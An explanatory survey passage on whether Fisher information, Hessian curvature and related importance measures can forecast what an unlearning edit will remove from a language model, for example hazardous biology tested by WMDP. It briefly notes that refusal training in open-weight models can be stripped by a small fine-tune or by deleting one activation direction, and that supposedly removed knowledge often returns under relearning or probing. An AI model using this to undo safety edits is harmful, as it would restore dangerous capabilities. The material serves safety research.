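# Can parameter importance measures forecast which capabilities a safety edit will remove?

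## What does it mean to forecast the result of a safety edit?

A safety edit is a change to a trained language model that is meant to make it less dangerous. Suppose a model answers medical questions well but also contains too much knowledge about how to make a virus spread. Its developer wants to remove the hazardous biology and keep the medicine. Developers usually run an edit, test the result, and try again with other settings if the edit removed too little or too much. A forecast would replace some of that trial and error. The developer would use measurements of the unedited model to estimate how much of the hazardous biology an edit will remove and which other capabilities it will remove.

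Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, ran an early edit of this kind on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Accuracy on their test of hazardous biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the score on its virology section dropped heavily. The model had lost introductory virology, which any medical student needs, along with the dangerous kind.

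### How a model loses a capability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and is the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. A small step along the gradient raises the loss, and training lowers it by taking a very large number of small steps in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning continues training for a shorter time on a smaller, chosen body of text.

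A capability-removal fine-tune, usually called unlearning in the literature, is further training meant to make a model lose a chosen body of knowledge or skill. In principle the developer could retrain the model from scratch without the offending text, but this is usually too expensive. The developer instead edits the existing weights using a forget set of text that represents what the model should lose and a retain set that represents what it should keep. For the biology edit, Li and colleagues used research papers from PubMed, a biomedical index, as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They had also assembled a retain set of harmless biology, but left it out because the edit worked better when the two sets had little in common. They acknowledge the drawback that Wikipedia articles do not specify exactly which biology the model should keep.

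*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that often go by the same name. Untraining removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, while unlearning removes the whole concept or behaviour of which those examples are only a sample. The developer in the biology case needs unlearning, because a model that has forgotten certain papers but can still explain their subject is as dangerous as before.

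Most removal methods minimise a sum of two terms, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, set out as a general template:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The number λ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain loss is typically the ordinary prediction loss, and the methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent is the simplest choice. It reverses training on the forget set, so each step makes the forget text less probable. But the prediction loss has no upper bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent does not weaken its updates on examples the model has already forgotten, and the model soon produces gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with the retain loss added.

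Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a brake on the push. Write p for the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer and p₀ for the probability that the original model gave it. The forget loss is

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p/p₀))

where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β is a setting. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β). That factor is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer fades. With β = 1, an answer that has fallen to a ninth of its original probability gets a fifth of the original push. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO heads toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

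SimNPO, from Fan and colleagues, drops p₀ and uses the answer's average log-probability per token. They argue that because NPO measures progress from the original model, it gives too much weight to answers that model had barely learned and too little to those it had memorised.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces from the text. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) and other sources describe how RMU trains the weights so that the activations at one chosen layer move toward a fixed random direction on forget text and stay close to their original values on retain text. RMU grew out of a method that Li and colleagues applied to Zephyr and first called CUT. CUT used a more meaningful direction, the difference between the activations for a prompt about a novice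 and one about an expert, and needed to change only three neighbouring layers.

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes suppression, which lowers the probability of text about the target, from refusal training, which raises the probability of a reply such as "I cannot provide information on that." The refusal objective doesn't require removing the knowledge from the weights. Proud and Fram (2026) point out in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a small fine-tune or by deleting a single direction from the activations.

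They also show how a refusal can coexist with knowledge. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse questions about places, and both copies refused all 159 held-out questions. Then they asked about candidate answers one at a time and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, against 96.2% for the untouched model. (The evidence is a little weaker than it looks. A smaller model had proposed the candidates, and over all 159 facts its own most frequent proposal was right slightly more often than the refusing models' choice.)

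### Completeness and breadth

A forecast has to predict a safety edit's completeness and breadth. Completeness is how fully the edit removes the target capability, including whether a little retraining brings it back. Breadth is how far the damage spreads to capabilities the developer meant to keep, which many papers call collateral damage. Proud and Fram test both with thresholds. Performance on the retained capabilities may drop by at most ε, and performance on the target must stay below τ for every attack within a given budget and in every question format. This defines completeness by the worst case, so a low score on one test is only weak evidence of it.

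Breadth also needs limits, which are partly a matter of choice. When Proud and Fram tried to remove the programming language Perl, they allowed the share of working programs to fall by less than 0.10 in each of Python and Bash, and the loss on general text to rise by less than 0.05 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). A rise of 0.05 nats increases perplexity by about 5%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

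Perplexity is cheap to compute on any text, so it suits studies with many edits. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, took 100 forget sets from Wikipedia text and ran a separate edit for each. They divided perplexity after the edit by perplexity before it, for the forget set, for other passages on the same subject, and for passages on distant subjects. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under gradient ascent, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages:

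| Text tested | Perplexity, after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Distant subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The two measures give the same order but very different sizes. Perplexity on the forget set rose fivefold, yet the model still answered more than half of the questions. Importance measures are built to estimate changes in loss, but a developer mostly cares about what the model can still do, so a measure could forecast loss well and still forecast capability poorly.

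Su and colleagues also define a collateral damage ratio, which is the logarithm of the perplexity ratio on the text of interest divided by the same logarithm for the forget set. A value near 0 means the edit was selective, and a value of 1 means it damaged the other text as much as the target. The averages in the table give ratios of about 0.78 for the same subject and 0.52 for distant ones. Gradient ascent without a retain term is unselective. The gentler methods in the study, including NPO, caused far less damage but also far less forgetting.

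The standard test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues built from 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, so that publishing them does not give anyone dangerous instructions. The team held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and their models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after the edit. This is decent evidence that the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge, at least for multiple-choice questions. Researchers usually report WMDP for completeness and MMLU for breadth, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, a paper from November 2026, still does.

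An MMLU average can hide severe damage to one subject, as it did with virology, and a model with a low WMDP score may still have knowledge that other prompts would bring out. To check for such knowledge, an evaluator can run a relearning test, which involves briefly retraining the edited model, often on a handful of examples, and seeing whether the capability returns. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that it frequently does.

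### Forgetting by accident and on purpose

Neural networks also forget when nobody wants them to. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involve the number one, and then on sums that involve two. After a single round of training on the second set, the network could no longer do the first properly. They called this catastrophic interference, though it is now more often called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network spreads what it has learned over many weights, and new training changes those same weights.

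Work on preventing neural networks from forgetting old tasks produced the importance measures that a forecast might use. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses Fisher information to estimate how important each weight is to an old task, then penalizes changes to the important ones. Like the Hessian, Fisher information describes how sharply a loss rises as the weights change.

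There is good reason to expect such measures to also forecast how broad an edit's damage will be. The loss on medical text after an edit depends on the original weights and the update Δ (the weights after the edit minus the weights before it), not on why the weights changed. If an edit to remove virology changes weights that medical performance depends on, that performance drops just as it would if the same update had come from learning French. Such overlap is likely between hazardous and benign science because they share vocabulary and internal representations, as Ronchetti (2026) argues in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*. Ronchetti's remedy, taken from the same literature on learning tasks in sequence, is to confine the update to directions that activations on benign questions hardly use. An edit that is too strong can cause catastrophic forgetting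 so severe that the model produces meaningless output, as *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

Importance measures could forecast the breadth of a removal well but forecast badly how completely it removes the target ability, so the two need separate evidence. In accidental forgetting, the training objective contains no term for the old ability, and the weights drift away from it while they fit something new. In a deliberate removal, the objective pushes directly against the target ability for as long as the developer continues training. This can move the weights far from where importance was measured, so a measure that works for drift may fail.

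### Forecast or explanation

A forecast uses only what the developer has before the edit runs. That includes the original weights, the forget and retain sets, the tests, and the recipe (the method, learning rate, and number of steps). An after-the-fact explanation needs the finished update, Δ. Suppose a researcher measures the curvature of the medical loss along Δ and finds that it matches the medical damage across many edits. This would be a discovery about why damage happens, but it would not help the developer choose an edit. Once Δ exists, so does the edited model, and testing that model is easier than calculating the test result. To forecast the damage, the researcher would also have to estimate Δ before the edit.

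The distinction is easy to lose because statisticians say that one quantity "predicts" another whenever the two correlate, whichever came first. Su and colleagues use the word in the strict sense. Their predictor uses features of the texts, without gradients, edited models or any measurement taken after the edit. It is trained on finished edits on other forget sets, which is fair because the edit being forecast has not yet run.

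The most obvious benefit of a forecast would be fewer repeated runs. Proud and Fram tried 24 RMU configurations on geography facts, and every one exceeded their limits on collateral damage. Results also don't transfer reliably between models. One version of Ronchetti's method cut harmful compliance from 22.5% to 3.9% on Qwen3.5-4B, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% on Gemma-3-4B, a model of about the same size. Without a forecast, a developer could watch the run and try to stop in time, but a capability can drop sharply within a few steps. In one closely sampled run in which Proud and Fram edited all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the share of Perl problems solved declined slowly for hundreds of steps, then fell from 0.455 to 0.114 between steps 367 and 373. This single run on 33 problems doesn't show how common such drops are, but it does show that checkpoints fifty steps apart could miss one entirely.

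A forecast could also help the developer choose which capabilities to test. No test suite covers everything a model can do, and damage outside the suite goes unnoticed until a user runs into it. For Zephyr, a list of the capabilities most at risk would have shown the need to test virology from the start.

A forecast can also help keep a developer from wrongly concluding that an edit has removed knowledge. In the deepest of Proud and Fram's RMU edits, the models ranked the true completion first for only 47% to 60% of the geography facts, which suggests substantial forgetting. But the same models found the true answer every time when asked to judge the candidates by the probability of "Yes". A forecast that the knowledge would survive such an edit would have given the developer a reason to distrust the first score. Forecasts can mislead too, and Su and colleagues offer theirs as an early check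 before the final evaluation, which the developer still has to do.

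## What do Fisher information and Hessian curvature measure?

Importance measures estimate how much a capability depends on each weight, and most of them do so from the shape of the loss around the model's current weights. Write θ for the list of weights and L(θ) for the average loss on text that represents the capability, such as medical questions with their answers. The gradient g holds the slopes of this loss, and the Hessian H holds the rates at which those slopes change:

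gᵢ = ∂L/∂θᵢ

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

A diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along a single weight. An off-diagonal entry Hᵢⱼ measures how much the slope for weight i changes when weight j moves. The curvature along a unit vector v in weight space is vᵀHv, the sum of vᵢHᵢⱼvⱼ over all i and j. Near a minimum the slopes are almost zero, so a small move raises the loss by about half the curvature in that direction times the square of the distance.

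Researchers first used this fact to make networks smaller. In 1989 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla presented Optimal Brain Damage, which scores each weight by ½Hᵢᵢθᵢ², the estimated rise in loss from setting that weight to zero. The method deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Later importance measures mostly estimate the rise in loss from some other change to the weight.

### The Fisher matrix

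Second derivatives are awkward to compute for a network with billions of weights. Fisher information estimates curvature from first derivatives alone. Let x be the text so far, y a possible next token, and p(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. The Fisher matrix is

F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

where E is an average over texts x from the data and over tokens y that the model itself generates. The diagonal entry Fᵢ is the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to weight i. The correct answers play no part in it. F describes how fast the model's predictions change as its weights move, whether or not those predictions are right.

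Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that F exactly equals the expected Hessian of −log p(y|x) when the expectation is over the model's own outputs. The Hessian of −log p is the squared-gradient term above plus a second term, −∇²p/p. Averaged over the model's outputs, the second term becomes minus the second derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

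The Hessian of the loss on real text is a different matter, because there the text determines y. For models that turn scores into probabilities with a softmax, as language models do, it has the form

H = F + average of (residual × second derivatives of the scores)

The residual for a token is its predicted probability, minus 1 if that token came next. The extra term vanishes if the model predicts every token with certainty, or if the scores are linear in the weights. It also averages to about zero over a large dataset if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. A language model meets none of these conditions exactly. It comes closest to the last, so F should be a fair substitute for H on text like the training data and a worse one on text where the model is confidently wrong. Unlike F, H can also be negative in some directions, where the loss curves downward.

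### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses Fisher scores to protect an old task while a network learns a new one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, the preprint of their 2017 journal article, have training on the new task minimise

loss on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θ* is the list of weights at the end of the old task, Fᵢ comes from the old task's data, and λ sets how much the old task counts. They compare the penalty to a set of springs that hold the weights near their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most.

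The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If the two datasets are independent, the log-probability of the weights given both of them is, up to a constant, the log-likelihood of the new data plus the log-probability of the weights given the old data. The last term contains all the information from the old data, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a bell curve centred on θ*, and take F as the curve's precision (the inverse of its variance). The negative logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, which gives the penalty. A large Fᵢ means that the old data narrowly constrain the value of weight i.

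The derivation yields a penalty that uses the full Fisher matrix, (λ/2)(θ − θ*)ᵀF(θ − θ*), as set out in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025). EWC keeps only the diagonal, which for a model with seven billion weights reduces the number of entries from about 5 × 10¹⁹ to seven billion.

Keeping only the diagonal discards every interaction between weights. Suppose a prediction depends only on the sum of two weights, and every entry of their 2 × 2 Fisher matrix is 1. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, and the full matrix correctly gives a penalty of 0 (leaving out the factor λ/2). Raising both by 1 gives a penalty of 4. The diagonal alone gives 2 in both cases. Fine-tuning moves many weights together, so these errors can add up or cancel, and the diagonal scores can't be used to tell which.

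Fisher scores are still informative. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. When they penalized changes to every weight equally, the network retained the first task fairly well but could not change enough to learn the second. When they set the strength of each weight's penalty by its Fisher score, the network learned the second task and retained the first.

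They also tested the Fisher scores directly by training an agent to play the video game Breakout, adding random noise to its weights, and measuring its game score. Noise that was larger where the Fisher score was lower did less harm than the same amount spread evenly. Noise added only in directions where the Fisher estimate was zero should in theory have had no effect, but it did as much harm as the noise shaped by the Fisher scores. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights are unimportant. This error is worrying in a forecast of collateral damage because it would lead a developer to expect an edit to be harmless when it isn't.

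The same paper introduced the Fisher overlap, a way to compare two tasks. If a and b are the two tasks' scores, each scaled to sum to 1, the overlap for diagonal scores is Σ√(aᵢbᵢ), the cosine between the two lists of square roots. It is 0 when the tasks depend on entirely different weights and 1 when their scores are proportional. For two digit-classification tasks that differed only in a small square of shuffled pixels, the overlap was high throughout the network. When nearly the whole image was shuffled differently, the overlap was low in the early layers and higher near the output, where both tasks used the same ten labels.

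### Why well-learned knowledge can look unimportant

Much of the code that goes by the name of Fisher information computes something else. To get the true Fisher, a program has to draw y from the model's predictions. It is simpler to use the label in the dataset, and the result is the empirical Fisher:

F̃ᵢ = average over the data of (∂log p(y|x)/∂θᵢ)², with y the actual label

The true Fisher can be nine times the empirical Fisher even in a model with one weight, w. The model chooses between yes and no, its input is always 1, and its probability for the correct answer is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The slope of the log-probability is 1 − p for the correct answer and −p for the wrong one. At p = 0.9, the true Fisher is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The empirical Fisher uses only the correct answer, so it is 0.1² = 0.01.

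| Probability of the correct answer | True Fisher, p(1 − p) | Empirical Fisher, (1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

Because the score in this model is linear in the weight, the true Fisher equals the Hessian. The empirical Fisher is one-ninth of that value when the model is right with 90% confidence and 99 times that value when it is badly wrong. It also reverses the order of the two cases, giving the weight far more importance when the model is wrong than when it is right, so well-learned knowledge can look unimportant.

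The true Fisher reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since it also shrinks as p approaches 1. A small change to w hardly affects a confident answer, but a deliberate removal is a large change. Suppose an edit pushes the model from p = 0.99 to p = 0.01, which takes w from about 4.6 to −4.6. The loss rises by 4.6, but the EWC penalty for the same move, with λ = 1 and the true Fisher, is only 0.42.

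Kunstner and colleagues object to the empirical Fisher as a measure of curvature in general. Despite its name, it isn't a sample estimate of the Fisher matrix, because its labels don't come from the model. They show that the two agree near a minimum, as defenders of the empirical Fisher argue, only if the model can represent the true distribution and there is enough data for its size. Large networks can often fit their training data almost perfectly, which sends the empirical Fisher toward zero while the Hessian generally stays above it. In their tests on simple classifiers, the empirical Fisher could be badly wrong at the minimum even for a model that classified well. They acknowledge that methods built on it often work, and suggest that it may help optimizers by adjusting for noise in the gradients. But an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher takes the same amount of computation, since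 it needs only one label per input from the model's own predictions.

Language models don't fit all their text perfectly, so their empirical Fisher won't vanish. But the tokens a model predicts worst could dominate the average, while the facts it knows best add almost nothing. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) found this pattern in a small classifier, where training examples with deliberately flipped labels dominated the empirical Fisher. In larger image-classification tests, individual examples' contributions spanned more than three orders of magnitude.

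How much does the choice matter in practice? van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, ran EWC with five versions of the Fisher scores. The network learned to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, in five tasks of two classes each. These are averages over 30 runs:

| How van de Ven computed the scores | Final accuracy | Training time |
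|---|---|---|
| Every label, weighted by the model's probability | 84.9% | 972 s |
| The same, on 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One label per example, sampled from the model | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Label from the data (empirical Fisher) | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Label from the data, with gradients summed over batches of 128 | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

The exact scores did best, beating the empirical versions by about 1.6 points, a little more than twice the standard error of each average. To save time, van de Ven recommends using fewer examples instead of a cruder formula. Using EWC at all mattered far more, and even its weakest version added over 13 points. On an easier digit benchmark, the versions' best results were practically the same.

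The versions differed much more in scale. The batch version adds up the gradients of many examples before squaring, so slopes of opposite sign cancel. Popular software libraries use it because they only have ready access to the summed gradient. On the digit benchmark, it needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact scores did. EWC users can tune λ to compensate, but someone forecasting how much a loss will rise can correct the scale only by first calibrating the forecast on finished edits. A formula that protects weights well enough may therefore still be useless for predicting damage.

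*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the EWC penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the main loss and had no effect. The team had computed the importance scores by squaring batch gradients after training had converged. So they computed the scores at the tenth pass through the data instead, while the gradients were still large. A developer who starts from someone else's finished model usually can't compute scores from that early in training.

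Others have changed the formula. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) identify the same weakness in EWC and reverse the sign of the model's scores when computing importance. (What they call the Fisher matrix is the empirical Fisher, because they use labels from the data.) In the one-weight model, this changes p from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises the importance from 0.01 to 0.81. Wiest instead divides each example's contribution by the squared length of the loss gradient at the model's output. This makes the importance 1 at every value of p, apart from a small damping term that prevents division by zero.

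The evidence for these repairs is mixed. Liu and Chang report large gains over EWC on image benchmarks, but Wiest found their method slightly worse than EWC on one image-classification benchmark and much better on an image-segmentation benchmark. Wiest's own correction added 2.00 percentage points of accuracy on the classification benchmark (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07) and made little difference on a language benchmark. Neither corrected score is still a curvature, so a developer can't read it directly as an expected rise in loss.

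### Measures based on the training path or the output

Synaptic Intelligence, from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measures how much each weight contributed to learning a task. At every training step, the slope gₖ times the change in weight k is approximately that weight's share of the change in loss. Adding up the shares over the whole run gives

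ωₖ = −∫ gₖ(t) θₖ′(t) dt

Ωₖ = ωₖ / (dₖ² + ξ)

where dₖ is how far the weight moved from start to finish and ξ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Ωₖ then takes the place of the Fisher score in a penalty like EWC's. The division by dₖ² turns a drop in loss into something like a curvature. For a loss that is exactly quadratic, with no interactions between weights, Zenke and colleagues show that Ωₖ is proportional to the diagonal of the Hessian.

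EWC needs only the finished weights and some data, while Synaptic Intelligence needs a record of the training run, which makes it a poor fit for editing an existing model. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Memory Aware Synapses* that Synaptic Intelligence can also miss weights that a fine-tuned model uses heavily but that barely moved during fine-tuning because pretraining had already set them well.

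Their own measure, Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), leaves out the loss altogether. It scores a weight by how strongly the model's output responds to it:

Ωᵢ = average over inputs x of |∂‖f(x)‖²/∂θᵢ|

Here f(x) is the list of output scores and ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. MAS needs no labels, and it doesn't shrink to zero as the loss nears its minimum. In the one-weight model it equals 2|w|, which is 4.4 at p = 0.9 and 9.2 at p = 0.99, so it grows with confidence. But it is also 9.2 when the model is just as confident in the wrong answer, and 0 when the model is undecided. Liu and Chang describe another flaw, "redundant protection". A large negative score adds heavily to ‖f(x)‖² even though that output already has almost no probability and changing its score would hardly matter. This could be a bigger problem for language models, where nearly all possible next tokens have a probability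 close to zero.

The measures may often agree in practice despite these differences. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) presents theory and experiments in which both Synaptic Intelligence and MAS approximate the square root of the Fisher information. Synaptic Intelligence does so because of a bias in how it estimates the path integral, and this bias also explains most of the method's success. The resemblance has limits, because in the one-weight model MAS rises with confidence while the Fisher score falls.

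### What it costs to estimate curvature

The diagonal Fisher is practical to compute even for large models because it takes only one stored number per weight and one backward pass (the calculation that produces a gradient) per example. The exact version needs a separate gradient for every possible output. That is easy with two classes but impractical with the tens of thousands of tokens in a language model's vocabulary, so language models usually require sampling tokens from the model instead. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) further reduces the computation by using a fixed-size random batch of data.

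Reusing numbers from training takes even less compute. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) uses such averages in place of Fisher scores, and in EWC they worked significantly better than treating all weights alike. But they reflect the data the model last trained on, so averages left over from general training can't separate the weights that matter for virology from those that matter for the rest of medicine.

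K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, recovers some of the interactions between weights that the diagonal discards. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) approximates each layer's part of the Fisher matrix as a product of two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two factors have about 34 million in total, twice the number of weights in the layer. A K-FAC update takes several times as much computation as an ordinary gradient step. The approximation treats inputs and output gradients as independent, and in its simplest form it ignores interactions between layers.

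Researchers can also use the Hessian without computing the full matrix. A Hessian-vector product, Hv, takes about as much computation as a few gradients, and its dot product with v gives the curvature along the direction v. Finding the direction of greatest curvature takes many such products. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, note that the search can take hundreds of rounds and may not converge. The fast attention code that large language models depend on also often lacks the second derivatives needed for these products. As a result, most studies that measure curvature this way have used networks of around ten million weights.

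Kalra and colleagues' alternative, critical sharpness, needs only forward passes, in which the model computes its loss without any gradients. The method moves the weights from θ to θ − ηu, where u is the optimizer's current update direction. It doubles or halves the step size η until the loss passes its starting value, then narrows down the smallest η at which the loss rises. Critical sharpness is 2/η, so a smaller η means higher curvature. If the loss is roughly quadratic, this is close to uᵀHu/uᵀg, the curvature along u relative to the slope. The search usually takes five or six forward passes. Kalra and colleagues applied it to checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights.

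They also define a relative version, which measures the curvature of one loss along the update for another. A developer could in principle compute it for medical text along the first step of a virology removal, before running the rest of the edit. But the definition assumes that a very small step lowers the loss being measured. If even a very small step raises the loss on medical text, the critical step size is zero and the measure is infinite, whether the damage is slight or severe.

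### Why raw curvature depends on scale

Two networks can behave identically and still have very different curvatures. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this for networks with rectified units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next layer by 10 leaves every output the same. But a change to the first layer's weights must now be ten times as large to have the same effect, so that layer's curvature falls by a factor of 100, while the next layer's rises by a factor of 100. With a suitable factor in place of 10, this rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily high. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) reaches a consistent result for networks without rectifiers.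 Many current language models allow a similar rescaling, because their feed-forward layers multiply two projections of the input together and pass the product to a third set of weights.

Diagonal Fisher scores change by the same factors, so comparing them between layers or models is risky. Comparing two capabilities' scores on the same weight in one model is safer, because the rescaling multiplies both scores by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. (Two unlearning methods, FILA and VILA, rely on such ratios to choose which weights to edit.) However, an overlap that sums over all weights can change. Suppose medicine and virology both score 1 on the same first-layer weight, while medicine scores 1 and virology scores 0 on a second-layer weight. The cosine between their scores is 0.71. After the rescaling by 10, medicine has scores of 0.01 and 100, virology has 0.01 and 0, and the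 cosine falls to 0.0001, even though the model still gives exactly the same answers.

Rescaling the weights and their changes together leaves the product Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² unchanged, because the effects on its two factors cancel. The same is true of the Optimal Brain Damage score. But ordinary gradient descent doesn't rescale its steps to match the weights. The rescaling makes the first layer's gradients ten times smaller, whereas an equivalent step would have to be ten times larger. The same editing procedure can therefore damage different capabilities in two models that behaved identically before the edit.

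## How could an importance measure be turned into a forecast?

An importance measure describes how a capability depends on the weights before the edit. A forecast also needs an estimate of how the edit will move those weights. For a capability c, such as answering medical questions, let g_c and H_c be the gradient and Hessian of its loss at the original weights θ. If the edit adds Δ to the weights, the loss changes by approximately

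g_c · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H_c Δ

This estimate comes from treating the loss along the straight line from θ to θ + Δ as a function of t, where the parameters are θ + tΔ and t goes from 0 to 1. At t = 0, the function's slope is g_c · Δ and its second derivative is Δᵀ H_c Δ. A parabola with that slope and second derivative changes by exactly the amount above between t = 0 and t = 1. The estimate is good if the function's second derivative stays roughly constant along the line.

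The curvature along an update of any length, called the directional curvature, is

κ(Δ; H_c) = Δᵀ H_c Δ / ‖Δ‖²

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, so the second term equals ½‖Δ‖²κ. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this term alone to estimate how much general ability a model loses in fine-tuning. They argue that long pretraining leaves the gradient of the pretraining loss close to zero. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly treats the first term as learning the new task and the second as forgetting old ones.

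Dropping the first term is riskier when forecasting the effects of a removal. The gradient over all pretraining text can be near zero because it averages gradients that point in different directions for medicine, law and programming. The developer wants a separate forecast for each of these, so the calculation should keep g_c unless it has been measured and is small.

Importance scores can stand in for the Hessian H_c. With the diagonal Fisher scores Fᵢ, the second term becomes ½ Σ FᵢΔᵢ², which is the EWC penalty with λ = 1. A forecast also needs a substitute for the update Δ, which doesn't exist before the run. Watts and colleagues point out that even someone who knows the fine-tuning task may not know the direction of the update, and their tests of the formula use the actual update from each finished run.

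### Substitutes for the update

The most direct substitute is the forget-set gradient. Let g_f be the gradient of the prediction loss on the forget set. The first step of plain gradient ascent with learning rate η is Δ = ηg_f, and it changes the loss on capability c by about

η g_c · g_f + ½ η² g_fᵀ H_c g_f

The dot product g_c · g_f is positive if making the forget text less probable also makes the text for c less probable.

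Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, extend the dot product to a whole run. If the learning rate is small, the gradients at later steps are almost the same as those at the start, so the steps add up to one long step in the original direction. The change in any loss is then proportional to the dot product of its gradient and the removal objective's gradient. They call this dot product the G-effect. They warn that the approximation can have large errors once the weights have moved far, so they recompute the G-effect at every step of the edit. This is more accurate, but the developer has to run the edit to get the intermediate weights.

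Their results show that the starting G-effect can be a poor predictor of later harm. They used gradient ascent to remove 5% of TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, from Llama-2-7B in about 60 steps. The G-effect on the forget set began near 0 and fell to about −350,000, and the values on the other data followed a similar path. Most of the harm occurred between steps 20 and 40.

A developer can also split the dot product by example. *Confess What You Know* (2026) separates forget-set text that the model had memorised from text it had never seen. Across the steps of a gradient-ascent run, the unseen text accounted for most of the rise in the retain loss. If the same split is visible at the starting weights, a developer could remove the unseen text from the forget set before the edit.

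The gradient can also be combined with importance scores. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for ordinary further training, weighting each candidate document's gradient by the pretrained model's Fisher information to decide whether to train on the document. For a removal, the corresponding score would be Σ Fᵢg_fᵢ², where Fᵢ is weight i's Fisher information for the capability at risk and g_fᵢ is its forget-set gradient. The score needs only these two values for each weight, and both are available before the edit.

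A short trial run gives a more realistic direction, because it includes the effects of the optimizer, the batches and the retain set. Suppose a few steps produce an update Δ₁, and the developer expects the full edit to go s times as far in the same direction. The forecast is

s g_c · Δ₁ + ½ s² Δ₁ᵀ H_c Δ₁

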